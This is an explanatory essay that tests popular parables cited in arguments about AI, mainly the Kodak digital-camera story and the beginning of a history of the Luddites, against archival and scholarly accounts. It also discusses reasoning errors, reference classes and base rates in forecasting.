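# How accurate are the history and business stories used in arguments about AI: Kodak, the Luddites, horses and Y2K

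## What are these four stories supposed to prove about AI?

People arguing about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite Kodak, the Luddites, the working horse and the Y2K bug. Kodak is an American company that once dominated the market for photographic film. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. Horses did much of the hauling, ploughing and carrying in the United States before engines replaced them. The Y2K ("year 2000") bug was a fault in how many computer programs stored dates. In the late 1990s, governments and companies feared that it would crash their systems on 1 January 2000.

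Each case has become a parable, a short historical story that people tell for its lesson, here one about AI. The popular version is the story as it usually appears in talks, articles and posts, and the corrected version is the one that the best available records and scholarship support. The two can differ greatly, though this does not always weaken the lesson. This section gives the popular versions, errors included, with the claim about AI that people usually draw from each.

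### The popular versions

In the Kodak story, a young engineer named Steven Sasson built the first digital camera in 1975, and his managers held it back to protect the company's profits from film. Other companies sold digital cameras instead, and by 2012 Kodak was bankrupt. Mogg (2026) reports in *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* that the first camera took 23 seconds to record one black-and-white picture onto a cassette tape, and that in 1989 Kodak declined to sell a far better one, "apparently fearful that it would ruin its film sales".

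The usual moral is that companies must adopt AI or die. A company blog post, SmartR AI's *AI is the future, but we don't do that yet!*, lists Kodak with Nokia and Sears as giants that ignored a shift in technology, and asks the reader, "Will You Adapt or Die?" The Expert Podcast's *The AI Takeover Myth* uses Kodak to warn that most companies will fail the "AI test". The newsletter *The $10 Billion Mistake* applies the moral to careers, arguing that fear killed Kodak, that AI is today's digital camera, and that the person who takes your job will be someone who uses AI. Fortune (2025) draws the usual moral from Blockbuster instead, a video-rental chain it describes as "gone" three years after Netflix began streaming. *Kodak Never Left* (Ligot, 2026) calls the tale of dinosaurs ignoring a meteor the "laziest story about Kodak", but still draws a lesson about AI from the company.

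The Luddite story is that English textile workers, afraid of the future, smashed the machines that threatened their jobs, but the machines spread anyway and everyone ended up richer. People draw two morals from it, often without separating them. One is that resistance is foolish. An investment newsletter, Schiff Sovereign, writes: "The Luddites were wrong in 1811. The AI doomsayers will be wrong today." The other is that resistance is futile, even when the workers' complaints are justified. The blog post *Luddites Didn't Stop Industrial Machinery; Cognitive Workers Won't Stop AI* (2026) makes this argument, even though by its account the machines cut wages, replaced skilled labor with cheaper labor, lowered the quality of the cloth and moved the gains to the owners.

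The horse story is used to argue that AI can make people economically useless, as the car did to horses. In the story, generations of new technology gave horses easier work, and a horse around 1900 might have expected more of the same. Then the car arrived, and the American horse population peaked in 1915 and only fell after that. The best-known version is a video by CGP Grey, *Humans Need Not Apply* (2014), which imagines an optimistic horse predicting "new jobs for horses we can't imagine" (quoted on the comment-collecting site HN Theater). Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry* quotes Grey as saying that mechanical muscles pushed horses out of the economy and that "mechanical minds will do the same to humans". *The ownership of the machines* (2014), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, summarizes the video's advice to anyone who doubts that robots can replace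 them as to look back at the horses and at what robots can do now. In his talk *Horses* (2025), Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, applies the story to his own job.

In the popular version of the Y2K story, programmers saved memory by storing each year as two digits, so computers would take 2000 for 1900. Experts predicted that planes would fall, reactors would melt down and missiles would launch. The world spent a hundred billion dollars on repairs, and then nothing happened. The psychologist Steven Pinker tells it this way in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and calls the possibility that AI will annihilate humanity a "21st-century version of the Y2K bug". The story is supposed to show that warnings of technological catastrophe are hype. A column from September 2026 still makes this point in its headline, *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and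 COVID Rolled Up* (Strom, 2026).

Besides citing Y2K, Pinker argues that fears of AI confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would hardly give it control without testing it. More recently, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that the dangers of AI are real but warns that "doomerism may be counterproductive". Alexander (2026), a blogger, remained critical, and in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

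### Two stories with two morals each

Mostly one side in arguments about AI uses the Kodak and horse stories, while both sides use the Luddites and Y2K. On those two, each side seems equally sure that history supports its view.

"Luddite" is still an insult. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, a *Washington Post* editorial said that such a ban "would make the Luddites look good", and Sanders felt he had to say that he was not one. Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, recounts the episode to reclaim the name. Nichols describes the Luddites as skilled workers who knew their machines well and correctly foresaw long factory hours for less pay, and argues that people uneasy about AI should be glad to be called Luddites. Lisle, in *Why I Am a Luddite*, rejects the familiar story of "Ignorance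 versus progress". Lisle argues that the workers were asking whom the machines worked for, and thinks people should ask the same about AI in 2026. This sympathetic account has spread well beyond activists. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, released a podcast by Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, and the American broadcaster NPR ran a word-of-the-week piece by Bowman (2026), *Get with the times*, on how "Luddite" became a term for technophobes. But some writers still use the word as an insult, as Pitcher (2026) does in *AI alarmism is all too human* when diagnosing a "toxic mixture of eschatological hysteria and Luddism".

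The Y2K story is also told in two ways. In one, it was a false alarm. In the other, skilled people prevented a disaster. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, uses the second version to call for urgent work on software flaws that AI can now find. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, complains that people look back at Y2K and "shrug or laugh" when they should see a challenge that society met. Pinker and Loeb both quote President Bill Clinton. Pinker cites his warning that this was "not one of the summer movies" as an example of alarm at the top of government, while Loeb cites his hope that Y2K would be "the first challenge of the twenty-first century successfully met". Dash and Loeb both think the danger was real, but they draw different lessons from it. Dash wants a mobilization of experts, whereas Loeb wants less attention to doomsday and more to how banks, telephone networks and energy companies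 quietly come to depend on AI because it is cheap and efficient.

People who draw opposing lessons about AI from these stories agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests. Both sides accept that the Luddites failed to stop the machines and that 1 January 2000 passed without catastrophe. They disagree about why, and about what else belongs in the story, so repeating the facts they share cannot settle the dispute.

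### How the argument runs

Written out in full, an argument from any of the four parables has the same form:

1. This happened.
2. It happened for this reason.
3. AI resembles the case in the respect that matters.
4. So expect the same with AI.

Pinker's use of Y2K can be read as an argument in four steps. Experts warned of catastrophe and none came (step 1). That is because the danger was never serious, and the warnings grew out of a human weakness for tales of technological doom (step 2). Warnings that AI will destroy humanity come from the same weakness (step 3), so that catastrophe will not come either (step 4). Pinker adds at the end that Y2K does not make every warning a false alarm, but many who borrow the story drop this qualification.

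Most tellers also leave out the middle steps. The two sentences from Schiff Sovereign give steps 1 and 4 and leave the reader to supply a reason and a resemblance. This is a large part of what makes parables persuasive, since readers rarely object to a premise that nobody has stated. The research group RethinkX, which argues that this time people are the horses, is an exception because it states step 3. It says that earlier machines could do only some tasks, so displaced workers could retrain for others, but that general-purpose AI and humanoid robots will be able to do the new tasks too. The horse story adds little to this argument, because the conclusion depends on whether machines will do every task better or more cheaply than people, which no fact about horses can decide.

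People who tell these stories may only want to show that something can happen, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. Grey, for example, remarks in the video that no law of economics guarantees better jobs for horses as technology improves. One true case is enough to show that something can happen, but showing that it will happen again takes much more evidence. Tellers move from the first claim to the second without saying so.

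### Four kinds of error

In an invented example, people often say that the Ostrand ferry company laughed at the new bridge and went bankrupt within a year, so every company should adopt AI. This argument could go wrong in four ways.

- A wrong fact: the ferry company in truth ran at a profit for another twenty years.
- A wrong cause: it did go bankrupt within the year, but because its cashier had stolen the reserves.
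- A missing part that changes the lesson: the bridge did ruin the company, which had tried to buy the bridge and met with a refusal from the county.
- A likeness to AI that does not hold: the whole story is true, but the bridge took the ferry's passengers, and the AI under discussion only draws up timetables.

A wrong fact undermines step 1, and a wrong cause undermines step 2. A false likeness undermines step 3, even if the history is correct. One commenter quoted at HN Theater objects to the comparison in Grey's video, saying that horses were never workers, only tools that workers used. A missing part is the hardest fault to catch, because every sentence in the story can be true. In the Ostrand case, adding the missing part changes the lesson from one about complacency to one about companies that see the danger but cannot avoid it.

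If the ferry company lasted eighteen months instead of twelve, the teller was careless but the lesson still holds. An error matters if step 4 no longer follows from the other steps once the fact is corrected. Even then, the conclusion may be true for other reasons. A firm might be wise to adopt AI even if everything its consultant said about Kodak was false. People who correct parables can make all four errors themselves, perhaps more easily, because a surprising correction is also a good story.

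Checking for wrong causes takes extra care, because a claim about a cause is also a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. Saying that repairs prevented a Y2K disaster implies that there would have been one without them. Nobody can observe a year 2000 without repairs, but people can look for places that made few or no repairs. Pinker does this when he argues that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems. The next step is to check whether those countries and businesses really resembled the ones that did prepare.

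### From one case to many

Even a parable free of all four errors is only one case, which is weak evidence for a forecast, so forecasters usually collect more. Suppose forty ferry companies have faced a new bridge and thirty of them closed within ten years. The forty companies are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to forecast from. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class, here 75 percent. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from that 75 percent when asked about a forty-first company, before considering its boats, debts or management.

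Several writers judge warnings about AI by how earlier warnings turned out. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats fear of AI as the latest of many panics and holds that every earlier one was mistaken, which would make the base rate zero. Its examples include a 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. The political scientist John Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) uses different examples, mostly about war, including Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that nothing could prevent nuclear war. Recht, who teaches a seminar on forecasting, prefers in *The Doom Franchise* (2026) to compare AI forecasts with the computer models that predicted collapse from population growth in the 1970s. Each writer has chosen a reference class, and that choice needs defending because a different class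 can give a different base rate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists similar failed predictions but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs judging apart from the trend.

Mueller also jibes that people who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent will be able to say they were 90 percent right if the decade passes safely. Such a forecast does make a safe decade likely, so a single outcome can barely test it. This is one more reason to want a class of cases.

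A class of cases can mislead if they were selected, for example, because they are famous or make a good story. Kodak, Nokia, Sears and Blockbuster appear in articles about AI because they fell. A company that ignored a new technology that came to nothing leaves no anecdote, so a list of famous failures cannot show how dangerous it is to ignore a new technology. Lists of panics have the same problem, because people mostly call a warning a "panic" after it has failed. Y2K belongs on such a list if Pinker is right about it, but not if Dash and Loeb are right that it was a sound warning that people heeded.

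## Did Kodak fail because it ignored the digital camera?

Kodak did not ignore the digital camera. It worked on digital photography for decades and sold more digital cameras in the United States than any rival in 2004 and 2005, but still went bankrupt in January 2012. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) reconstructs what the company did from its archives, annual reports and stock analysts' notes from the time.

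Still, the popular version is partly true. Kodak did hold back some digital projects because it feared losing film sales, and people who worked there disagree about how much this harmed the company.

### The 1975 prototype

Kodak was working on electronic pictures before Steven Sasson arrived. In the 1950s, Kodak designed a camera system for American surveillance satellites that developed film in orbit, scanned it and sent the pictures to Earth by radio. In 1972, it assigned 22 researchers to develop electronic image sensors, and they had a working one by 1979. Sasson worked separately, in an equipment laboratory. His boss let him choose between modeling exposure control for movie cameras and finding a use for a charge-coupled device (CCD), a light-sensing chip based on technology that Bell Labs had developed in 1969. Sasson chose the CCD. By December 1975, he had a camera the size of a toaster,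 with a lens from a bin of used movie-camera parts. It took 100-by-100-pixel pictures, which he played back on a television.

In an interview for PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Sasson remembers that managers reacted with "curiosity and skepticism". They asked why anyone would want to take pictures this way when nothing was wrong with ordinary photography, and how long it would take before consumers could use such a camera. Sasson did not know, so he asked Kodak's research labs how many pixels would match the worst consumer film format he could think of. They told him a million, or two million for color. Going from the camera's 10,000 pixels to two million is a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings, which would take about 15 years if chips doubled in capacity every two years. Sasson told the managers it would take 15 to 20 years.

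Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, managers thought the pictures were too coarse and the camera too expensive, and they doubted that customers wanted to see their photos on a television.

These were sound objections, as Sony soon found out. In August 1981 it showed a prototype electronic still camera, the Mavica, in Tokyo and estimated its price at about $660. The Mavica had fewer than 280,000 pixels, while a frame of 35 mm film held the equivalent of about ten million. Sony took six more years to bring it to market, at $4,000 in the United States, and the likely buyers were newspapers. Canon had begun selling a $2,595 electronic camera in 1986, and a photography magazine compared its prints to photographs on cheap newsprint. Sony had no film business to protect, so if Kodak's fear for its film had been the only thing keeping electronic cameras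 out of people's hands, Sony should have been selling them to families in the early 1980s.

The popular version also relies heavily on one remark. An early printing of it is in The Bend Bulletin's *At Kodak, some old things are new again* (2008), where Sasson describes management's reaction as "that's cute — but don't tell anyone about it". The article most likely began in *The New York Times*, because a blogger, lesliekbrown (2008), copied the same passage a month later with a photograph credited to that paper. The remark is the inventor's summary, some thirty years later, of how a group of managers felt, and in it he doesn't name a manager or describe an order. Kodak applied for a patent in May 1977 and received it in December 1978, which made public how the invention worked. Yet the V&A, a museum in London, states on a page of camera facts that Sasson was "under strict orders" to keep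 the technology secret.

A second quotation has been attached to the wrong camera. In 2015 *The New York Times* reported that Kodak's marketing department told Sasson it could sell his camera but wouldn't, because the camera would reduce film sales. The fact-checking site Snopes quotes this in its discussion of the 1975 prototype, and rates the story that Kodak hid the invention a "Mixture" of truth. But Mogg connects the refusal to the better camera of 1989, a 1.2-megapixel model with memory cards that Sasson built with a colleague, Robert Hills. The later date makes much more sense, and the 1989 camera is better evidence for the charge that Kodak was protecting its film. In 1975 Kodak had nothing fit to sell, while in 1989 it had a working camera and a reason to worry about it.

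### Three decades of digital products

*Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), an earlier draft of the same research, reports that by 1978 Kodak was forecasting that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which is what happened.

In 1986 Kodak built the first sensor with more than a million pixels (it had 1.4 million). Within a year the sensor was in a camera for factories and laboratories, which cost $11,500 to $18,000, and in a portable camera for the military. In 1991 Kodak introduced the DCS, which joined its electronics to a Nikon film-camera body. News photographers could now take digital pictures with lenses they already owned, but the camera cost $20,000 or more. Kodak sold 974 cameras in the series between 1991 and 1994.

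The first sign of a mass market was the Apple QuickTake 100 of 1994, which Kodak designed and made and Apple sold under its own name. Apple sold 80,000 in the first year, several times the total number of digital cameras sold before it. Worldwide sales of digital cameras passed a million a year in 1999. That autumn *Business Week* compared new consumer cameras from Kodak, Fujifilm and Sony, and preferred the picture quality of Kodak's.

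Kodak's digital work did not make money for a long time. In 1992 a stock analyst estimated that its electronic photography business had operating losses of $200 million to $400 million a year. Digital cameras did not outsell film cameras until 2002, and Kodak's digital photography business did not break even until 2003. Kodak was then about to lead the American digital camera market, and Apple released the iPhone four years later.

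Kodak next turned to home inkjet printers. It made Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, its chief executive in 2005 and launched a line of printers in 2007. The plan was reasonable, since printer companies make their money on ink, much as Kodak had on film. But people with smartphones had little use for a small separate camera, and they showed each other pictures on the screen instead of printing them. Kodak ran short of cash as it paid to build up a struggling printer business and close down its film business at the same time.

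Kodak's 2012 bankruptcy was a reorganization, and the company emerged in 2013 much smaller, selling mainly commercial printing. In 2022 it announced that it would use some of its film-making machines to produce batteries for electric cars. People who say that Kodak "died" are exaggerating, but this only slightly weakens their argument, because the company's workers and shareholders lost nearly as much as if it had.

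### Why leading the market did not pay

The best explanation of the mechanism is in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016). Shih argues that Kodak's leaders saw digital photography coming but could not find a way to sustain the company on it. He ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003 and later taught at Harvard Business School. He has a reputation to defend, and would naturally rather blame the economics of cameras than the people who ran the camera business. But much of his argument is about how factories and component markets work, and readers can follow it without trusting his memory of meetings.

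Since the 1880s Kodak had sold cameras cheaply to sell film for them. George Eastman, the founder, estimated that each camera would lead to sales of at least twenty spools. *Missed Moments* (Moon 2019), a master's thesis based partly on Kodak's archives, puts the profit margin on film at about 80 percent around 1981. The margin was so high because film was very hard to make. For color film, machines had to lay up to 24 layers of chemicals at precise thicknesses on a moving sheet five feet wide, in the dark. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak.

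Digital cameras used no film, and by the late 1990s they were not hard to make. According to Shih, a good engineer could buy all the parts and build one, because the chip makers sold to anyone who would pay. Hundreds of companies entered the business, prices fell, and Kodak's skill with sensors no longer protected it much. Japanese electronics companies lost their advantage in the same way when flat screens made building a television mostly a matter of assembling parts, and Sony's Trinitron sets, once dominant, lost theirs too.

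At an 80 percent margin, $100 of film sales makes $80 in profit. A camera business with a margin of, say, 10 percent has to sell $800 worth of cameras to make the same profit. Kodak could therefore win most of the digital customers it wanted and still shrink.

Shrinking was expensive too. Kodak had built its film plants to run at enormous volume and could not simply scale them down. Shih recalls a type of film whose annual sales fell below a single production batch. Kodak could not store the excess, because film expires. Smaller batches wasted more time and material on setup, and smaller machines would have meant new investment in a declining product. If Kodak dropped a type of film, the photographers who used it had one more reason to go digital. For some years, prints for movie theaters kept the plants busy enough to cover their overheads, until theaters switched to digital projection.

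Shops that sold film had their own reasons to resist digital photography. Developing and printing was among the top sources of profit for many of them, and it brought each customer in up to three times per roll. Bob LaPerle, who worked on Kodak's website from 2000 to 2005, told the *Financial Times* that American pharmacy chains threatened to switch to Fujifilm if Kodak promoted its online photo gallery aggressively. Moon uses this to argue that some of the pressure to protect film came from outside Kodak. This is one man's recollection, but such a threat would have made sense for the chains.

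Debt also played a part in Kodak's decline. In 1988 Kodak bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion with borrowed money, mostly because it hoped to use its knowledge of chemicals to develop medicines. The purchase raised debt from 35 percent to more than half of its financing. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, found that Kodak's drug, chemical and photography businesses all needed investment, but only film was producing significant cash. Kodak spun off the chemical business and sold Sterling in pieces for about $6.2 billion in 1994, more than it had paid, not counting interest and inflation. So the Sterling debt did not directly cause Kodak's 2012 bankruptcy, but it pushed Kodak to give up its other large businesses and depend on photography a few years before film sales collapsed.

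Kodak's photocopiers are a useful comparison because they did not threaten its film business. In 1975 Kodak introduced a copier so good that a future head of Xerox compared its effect on Xerox to that of an atomic bomb. By 1978 Kodak had over half the market for high-volume machines. Then IBM entered that market and Xerox overhauled itself, and both had far larger sales forces. Kodak's share was under 20 percent by 1984, and the business struggled until Kodak sold its sales and service arm in 1996. Vinokurova and Kapoor present this as one of several attempts to find a successor to film. Kodak again led in a technology and failed to profit from it, and a wish to protect film cannot explain the failure in this case.

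### The case against Kodak's managers

Shih joined Kodak in mid-1997, and the most serious complaints concern the years before. Some appear in the reader comments under his article in MIT Sloan Management Review. Stephen Waybright worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on electronic and digital imaging. Waybright writes that by 1993 the engineers could see roughly when an online service for printing and sharing photos would become practical. Waybright's team had already built a system that sent digital pictures to a central print shop for next-day delivery. But Waybright says Kodak's strategy was to grow digital only where it was not "potentially parasitic to film".

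Jeffrey Hardy, another commenter at MIT Sloan Management Review, consulted for Kodak's motion-picture business in the early 1990s. His study predicted that digital would arrive quickly, but the people around the vice-president in charge rejected it out of hand. In his reply, Shih concedes that there were many people like that and that his own claim that top management understood covers only "a limited slice of history".

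Others inside the company said similar things. Kodak's chief technology officer, Bill Lloyd, said in an article The Bend Bulletin printed in 2008 that Kodak seemed to have developed "antibodies" against anything that might compete with film. Lloyd had been there five years and was still discovering digital projects that his predecessors had let languish. Sasson, who spent his whole career at Kodak, thinks the company was resistant and that a different approach could have changed the outcome. John Larish, who had worked on Kodak's marketing intelligence staff, wrote a book blaming one chief executive after another, although Moon finds that it often borders on a list of personal complaints.

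Kodak also bet on hybrids, products that combined film with digital technology. The main one was the Photo CD of 1992. Customers took pictures on film and got back the developed film and a disc of high-resolution scans, which they could view on a television through a special player. Kodak hoped the scans would make the fuzzy pictures from rival digital cameras look unacceptable. Customers also kept buying film, which suited Kodak.

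But there were good reasons for the hybrids. In the 1980s, four out of five film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and they took sharper pictures than electronic cameras at many times the price. A scan of a film negative was the best digital picture a family could get. Even among professionals, Kodak's experience at the Olympics could have supported an argument for either technology. Moon found that most of Kodak's digital booths stood unused at Barcelona in 1992, while photographers were queuing at them in Lillehammer in 1994. Yet the number of rolls of film Kodak processed also rose between those Games, from 130,000 to 135,000, and it expected 175,000 at Atlanta in 1996. In the end, the only hybrid to make a profit was the print kiosk, where customers could edit and print their pictures in a shop.

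Shih himself describes a fair amount of infighting. Managers from the film business wanted jobs in the digital division or control over how it sold its products. The film side bought its own online printing company, PictureVision, which conflicted with the work of Shih's division. In 2003 Kodak merged the film and digital divisions, ending the separation that management experts had recommended.

Academics have mostly sided with the critics. They call the problem inertia, the tendency of a successful organization to keep doing what made it successful. Lucas and Goh (2009) argue in *Disruptive technology* that Kodak's middle managers, culture and rigid bureaucracy kept it from responding quickly, even as its chief executives changed. Their paper extends the theory of disruption by the business scholar Clayton Christensen, some of whose examples have not held up when checked.

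Vinokurova and Kapoor went furthest in rejecting inertia as the cause of Kodak's failure in their 2022 draft, where they found "limited evidence of inertia" and called it an inaccurate explanation. By 2025, in the published article, they accepted that inertia was probably present in some decisions and denied only that it could explain the decline by itself. The later position is easier to defend. For the draft they interviewed 27 decision-makers who had spent an average of 24 years at Kodak and had reason to remember the company as far-sighted. The evidence about motives depends partly on those memories, though the sales figures and products do not.

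The popular version is therefore roughly right that Kodak tried to protect film, but wrong that it ignored digital cameras, which it was developing at the same time. The remaining question is whether a bolder Kodak would have survived. If it had sold Sasson's camera in 1989 and pushed digital cameras as hard as it could through the 1990s, it might have led the market sooner and by more. But Kodak lost money on digital cameras until 2003, and phones destroyed much of the market soon afterwards, so a larger share of it would not have replaced film.

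Waybright's missed chance is harder to dismiss, because a photo-sharing service does not need a factory, and phones would have sent it more pictures instead of putting it out of business. Kodak did run an online gallery, but it came too late and the pharmacy chains were watching it. Craig McGowan, a product manager in Shih's division, doubts that Kodak could have beaten Facebook at social networking or Apple at phones, since photography was only one part of what those companies offered. Success does seem unlikely, though nobody can show that it was impossible.

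Corrections of the Kodak story can also oversimplify. Collard's *The Kodak myth* rightly rejects the claim that Kodak was slow, but blames a single cause, that Kodak could not make a good camera by the 1990s. This is plausible for professional cameras. Kodak had been attaching its electronics to Nikon and Canon bodies, and it lost its hold on the professional market after Nikon released its own digital camera, the D1, in 1999. The explanation fits the consumer market badly, because Kodak led that market in the United States in 2004.

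### What Fujifilm did differently

Fujifilm is the strongest evidence that a film company could have survived. In 2000 it depended on film almost as much as Kodak did. PetaPixel's *Why Kodak Died and Fujifilm Thrived* (2018) gives film's share of revenue as 72 percent at Kodak and 60 percent at Fujifilm, and its share of operating income as 66 percent at both. (Harvard D3's *Fujifilm* puts film's share of Fujifilm's profit at almost 60 percent, which is still close to Kodak's.) Demand for film then fell by 90 percent in ten years, but Fujifilm stayed in business, and by 2011 film made up only 1 percent of its sales.

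Fujifilm survived mainly by applying its knowledge of chemicals and thin coatings to other products. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, mentions flat-panel screens, drugs and cosmetics. According to The Shashi's *Fujifilm Holdings*, a company history, the company cut about 5,000 jobs in a reform that began in 2004 but kept spending around ¥200 billion a year on research. It started selling cosmetics in 2007 and bought the drug maker Toyama Chemical in 2008. Its revenue in the year to March 2026 was ¥3.36 trillion, or about $21 billion.

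Fujifilm survived the collapse of film because it had large businesses outside photography. People sometimes say it embraced digital photography while Kodak hesitated, but both companies made digital cameras, and Kodak's were at least as good. Kodak had also tried to diversify earlier. It owned a library of 500,000 chemical compounds from its film research, and bought Sterling partly to turn some of them into drugs. By 1991 Kodak's health division brought in a quarter of its earnings, but by 1994 Kodak had sold Sterling, partly because of the debt.

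Investors had encouraged Kodak to concentrate on film. In 1992 a First Boston analyst complained that the company was taking cash from film, which it was good at, and spending it on businesses it was bad at. He or she said Kodak would be in good shape if it stopped. The advice was bad in hindsight, but it would have sounded sensible to most shareholders then, when film was still growing and very profitable.

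Shih concedes that Kodak might have followed Fujifilm's path, but says business schools don't teach managers to walk away from a great consumer business. Charles Green, one of the skeptical commenters at MIT Sloan Management Review, answers that some managers were learning to do that by the late 1990s. Green cites Intel, whose leaders decided that a new chief executive would give up memory chips, the business that had built the company, and so did it themselves. But Intel already had microprocessors to turn to. By the time film sales peaked, Kodak had sold or spun off the businesses it might have turned to.

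### What is left of "adopt AI or become Kodak"

The AI arguments that cite Kodak mostly depend on the parts of the story that are wrong. Kodak did adapt, at least in the sense that it built and sold digital cameras, so SmartR AI cannot use it as an example of a company that didn't. In 2004 Kodak would have passed almost any version of the Expert Podcast's "AI test" written for digital technology. The fear that *The $10 Billion Mistake* blames did play some part, but without it Kodak would still have had to sell cheap cameras against hundreds of competitors.

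It is fair to say that Kodak adopted digital technology too timidly before 1997. But if that was its mistake, the lesson for other companies is to undercut their own most profitable product years before customers force them to, and to accept heavy losses in the meantime, rather than simply to adopt the new technology. Few of the people who cite Kodak to sell AI projects recommend this, and Kodak's history cannot show that it works, because Kodak did not try it.

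The comparison with Kodak is also doubtful for most of the audience. Kodak sold film, which digital cameras made unnecessary, but a newspaper that bought one of Kodak's $20,000 digital cameras got its pictures faster and went on selling newspapers. A bank or a hospital deciding whether to use AI for its paperwork resembles the newspaper, so Kodak's fate is a poor guide to whether it would gain or lose by waiting.

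Some businesses do resemble Kodak. A translation agency, for example, sells something that AI now produces very cheaply, and its competitors and customers can buy the same software. Shih suggests that managers in this position ask whether a general-purpose technology is replacing their own, and whether ready-made parts let anyone enter the business. If so, he says, they should prepare for much lower margins. The agency probably has to use AI, because it will not be able to keep charging its old prices, but it should not expect to earn what it used to, however early it starts.

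"Adopt or die" is right that refusing to make digital cameras would not have saved Kodak, since demand for film would have collapsed anyway. But making them did not save it either, and starting early mostly meant two decades of losses. The slogan also leaves out timing, which was one of Kodak's hardest problems. Its managers had known since the 1970s roughly when film would end, but every year until then they had to decide how much money from film, which was still a very good business, to put into digital cameras, which were a bad one.

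## Were the Luddites against technology, and were they wrong?

The Luddites were not against technology in general. In one of their three regions, they broke a type of machine that was more than two hundred years old and that they worked on for a living. But in Yorkshire they wanted to keep labor-saving machines out of their trade altogether, which sympathetic accounts tend to leave out. They were right that those machines would ruin them. Britain as a whole grew much richer, though it took decades for ordinary wages to rise too.

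The name comes from Ned Ludd, in legend a Nottinghamshire apprentice who was told to "square his needles", meaning to adjust his knitting frame, and flattened the works with a hammer. Workers in three regions signed threatening letters with his name, and newspapers spread it further. Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, describes a letter from "E. LUD" that reached a Gloucestershire clothier in May 1812 and turned out to be by a fifteen-year-old employee. The signature is therefore little help in identifying who wrote a letter, but the letters are good evidence of what each group of workers wanted.

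The attacks began after trade blockades during the war with Napoleon had closed much of Europe, and then the United States, to British cloth. Poor harvests in 1810 and 1811 also drove up the price of food.

### Three trades and three machines

Around Nottingham, in the Midlands, the Luddites broke stocking frames, a type of knitting machine that dates from 1589. Knitters worked at home or in small shops for hosiers, the merchants who dealt in stockings. They rented their frames and owed the rent even when they had no work. A proper stocking was a tube, knitted in one piece. Wider frames had long been used to make other goods without dispute, but some hosiers had begun using them to knit flat cloth, which they cut up and sewed into stockings. These "cut-ups" were cheap and of poor quality, and people with little training could make them. The knitters believed that a royal charter banned such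 goods and allowed the frames that made them to be destroyed.

The Luddites' letters are mostly about prices and quality. One tells a hosier that nobody in four villages will take work unless it is "full price full fashion", and threatens to hang him if he offers any other kind. Early in 1811, knitters removed a part called the jack-wire from the frames they objected to, which disabled the frames without lasting damage. When the hosiers would not compromise, the knitters started smashing frames, first in the village of Arnold on 11 March. That November, attackers in Bulwell broke into a hosier's house after his side had shot one of the attackers dead. They destroyed his wide frames and his furniture, but not his ordinary frames.

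In Yorkshire, the workers were croppers, who finished woolen cloth. They raised its nap (the fuzzy surface) and cut it level with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap by machine, and the shearing frame cut it. Parliament had banned the gig mill in the sixteenth century but repealed the ban in 1809, although the croppers had campaigned for years to keep it. An 1812 letter to a Mr Smith, who owned some of "those detestable Shearing Frames", gives him a week to pull them down before 300 men come to do it. It offers no price or standard of work that would let him keep them.

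The croppers' raids succeeded at first because most of the frames were in small workshops. Then in April they attacked Rawfolds, a large mill whose owner had fortified it and had soldiers inside. Two attackers died of their wounds. Later that month, Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

In Lancashire and Cheshire, the target was the power loom, which wove cotton by steam in factories and had only just become profitable. Large crowds often attacked in daylight here, and the attacks overlapped with food riots and radical politics. Guards at a mill in Middleton killed five people. At Westhoughton, rioters burned down a mill with about 170 steam looms. A letter from "General Justice" told Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, that the senders had meant to burn his factory but held back for the sake of the other businesses in the building. It gave him seven days to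 remove the machines that prepared thread for power looms.

### Blind hatred or fair terms?

The Luddites left a hosier's ordinary frames alone, which is hard to reconcile with the popular story that they blindly hated machines. That story also depends on a mistake about the machines. A Project Syndicate column (2014) describes "new knitting frames" weaving yarn into cloth and the Luddites blaming the machines for their misfortune. Knitting frames do not weave, and most of those in Nottingham were of a very old type.

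*The machine breakers*, an essay by the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952), gives a better account by separating two kinds of machine-breaking. One was a way of bargaining and had little to do with what the machine did. Workers scattered over dozens of villages could not easily hold a strike together, since any hungry neighbor might take the work. Breaking the knitting frames guaranteed that the work stopped. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters were only striking against one firm because most of its workers owned their frames, so withdrawing their labor was enough. Against a firm that owned the frames, he explained, breaking them might work best.

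The other kind of machine-breaking Hobsbawm described came from real hostility to labor-saving machines, but even this was selective. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning machines with up to 24 spindles, which fit in a cottage, and destroyed larger ones, which suited only factories.

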